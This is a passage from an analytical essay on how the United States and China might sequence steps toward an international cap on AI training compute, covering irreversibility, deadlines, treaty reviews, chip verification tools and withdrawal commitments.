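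Barnett's analysis suggests another order, in which governments start with whatever will be hardest to fix later. He classes continued algorithmic progress and the development of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. He thinks a state's refusal to accept verification can be reversed. On this view, tracking chips is more urgent than agreeing on definitions, because governments can define terms later but can't easily find chips that have already been scattered. Barnett would also keep chip production in a few countries, partly through export controls, which are among Beijing's main complaints. The measures that keep a cap possible could therefore make China less willing to discuss one.

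### Keeping a sequence moving

Deadlines helped the ozone talks but not the Uruguay Round. A deadline probably helps most when missing it has consequences. For example, recognition of each other's tests or a set of chip licences could lapse unless the two sides had begun to give notice of training runs by the deadline. But an unrelated quarrel could then end useful cooperation, so a simple timetable would be safer for the incident channel itself. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". The two governments could promise to answer both by a fixed date.

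Regular reviews are easy to arrange, but they achieve little when one state can block any change, as the biological weapons talks show. Scher and colleagues' treaty calls for a review every three years. In that time, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 27 at the slowest rate in Barnett's range and 216,000 at the fastest. The draft also has a better safeguard, which lets its technical body change the thresholds between reviews unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, vetoes the change. Governments could go further and have the cap fall by a set factor each year unless they agreed to stop it. That would protect the cap from deadlock, but if the factor were too high, the cap would ban harmless work.

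Early projects can also produce tools that a cap would need. Scher and Thiergart list several that governments must start on early, including a chip registry, computing facilities that both sides trust, and better protection against the theft of model weights. One promising method limits the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a very slow external one, which could send out text but not carry the data that chips must exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could then check the cables without examining the owners' code.

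Developing verification tools early has strong historical support, since SALT relied more on satellites than on trust, and ozone monitoring later exposed illegal emissions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements and notes that many of the same measures recur in them, so governments could start building the tools before they agree on which limit to adopt. They would have to pay for equipment they might never use, and testing it could expose secrets. The American safety institute's change of purpose also suggests that either side could turn such tools against the other.

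In the learning models, early commitments can show what a rival intends only if a government planning to cheat would be hurt by making them, and the experiments partly confirm this. A government that was first to open a data centre to outsiders or pause a training run would lose some secrecy or some of its lead, and would have to defend that loss at home if its rival did nothing in return.

Commitments that are hard to undo would help once a limit was in force. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state would have to give a year's notice before leaving and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. They also mention a stronger version, in which each country could permanently shut off the other's chips. Either would address the danger of a departing state starting a large training run almost at once. But a government would need great confidence in its rival before letting it shut off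 chips in the government's own data centres.
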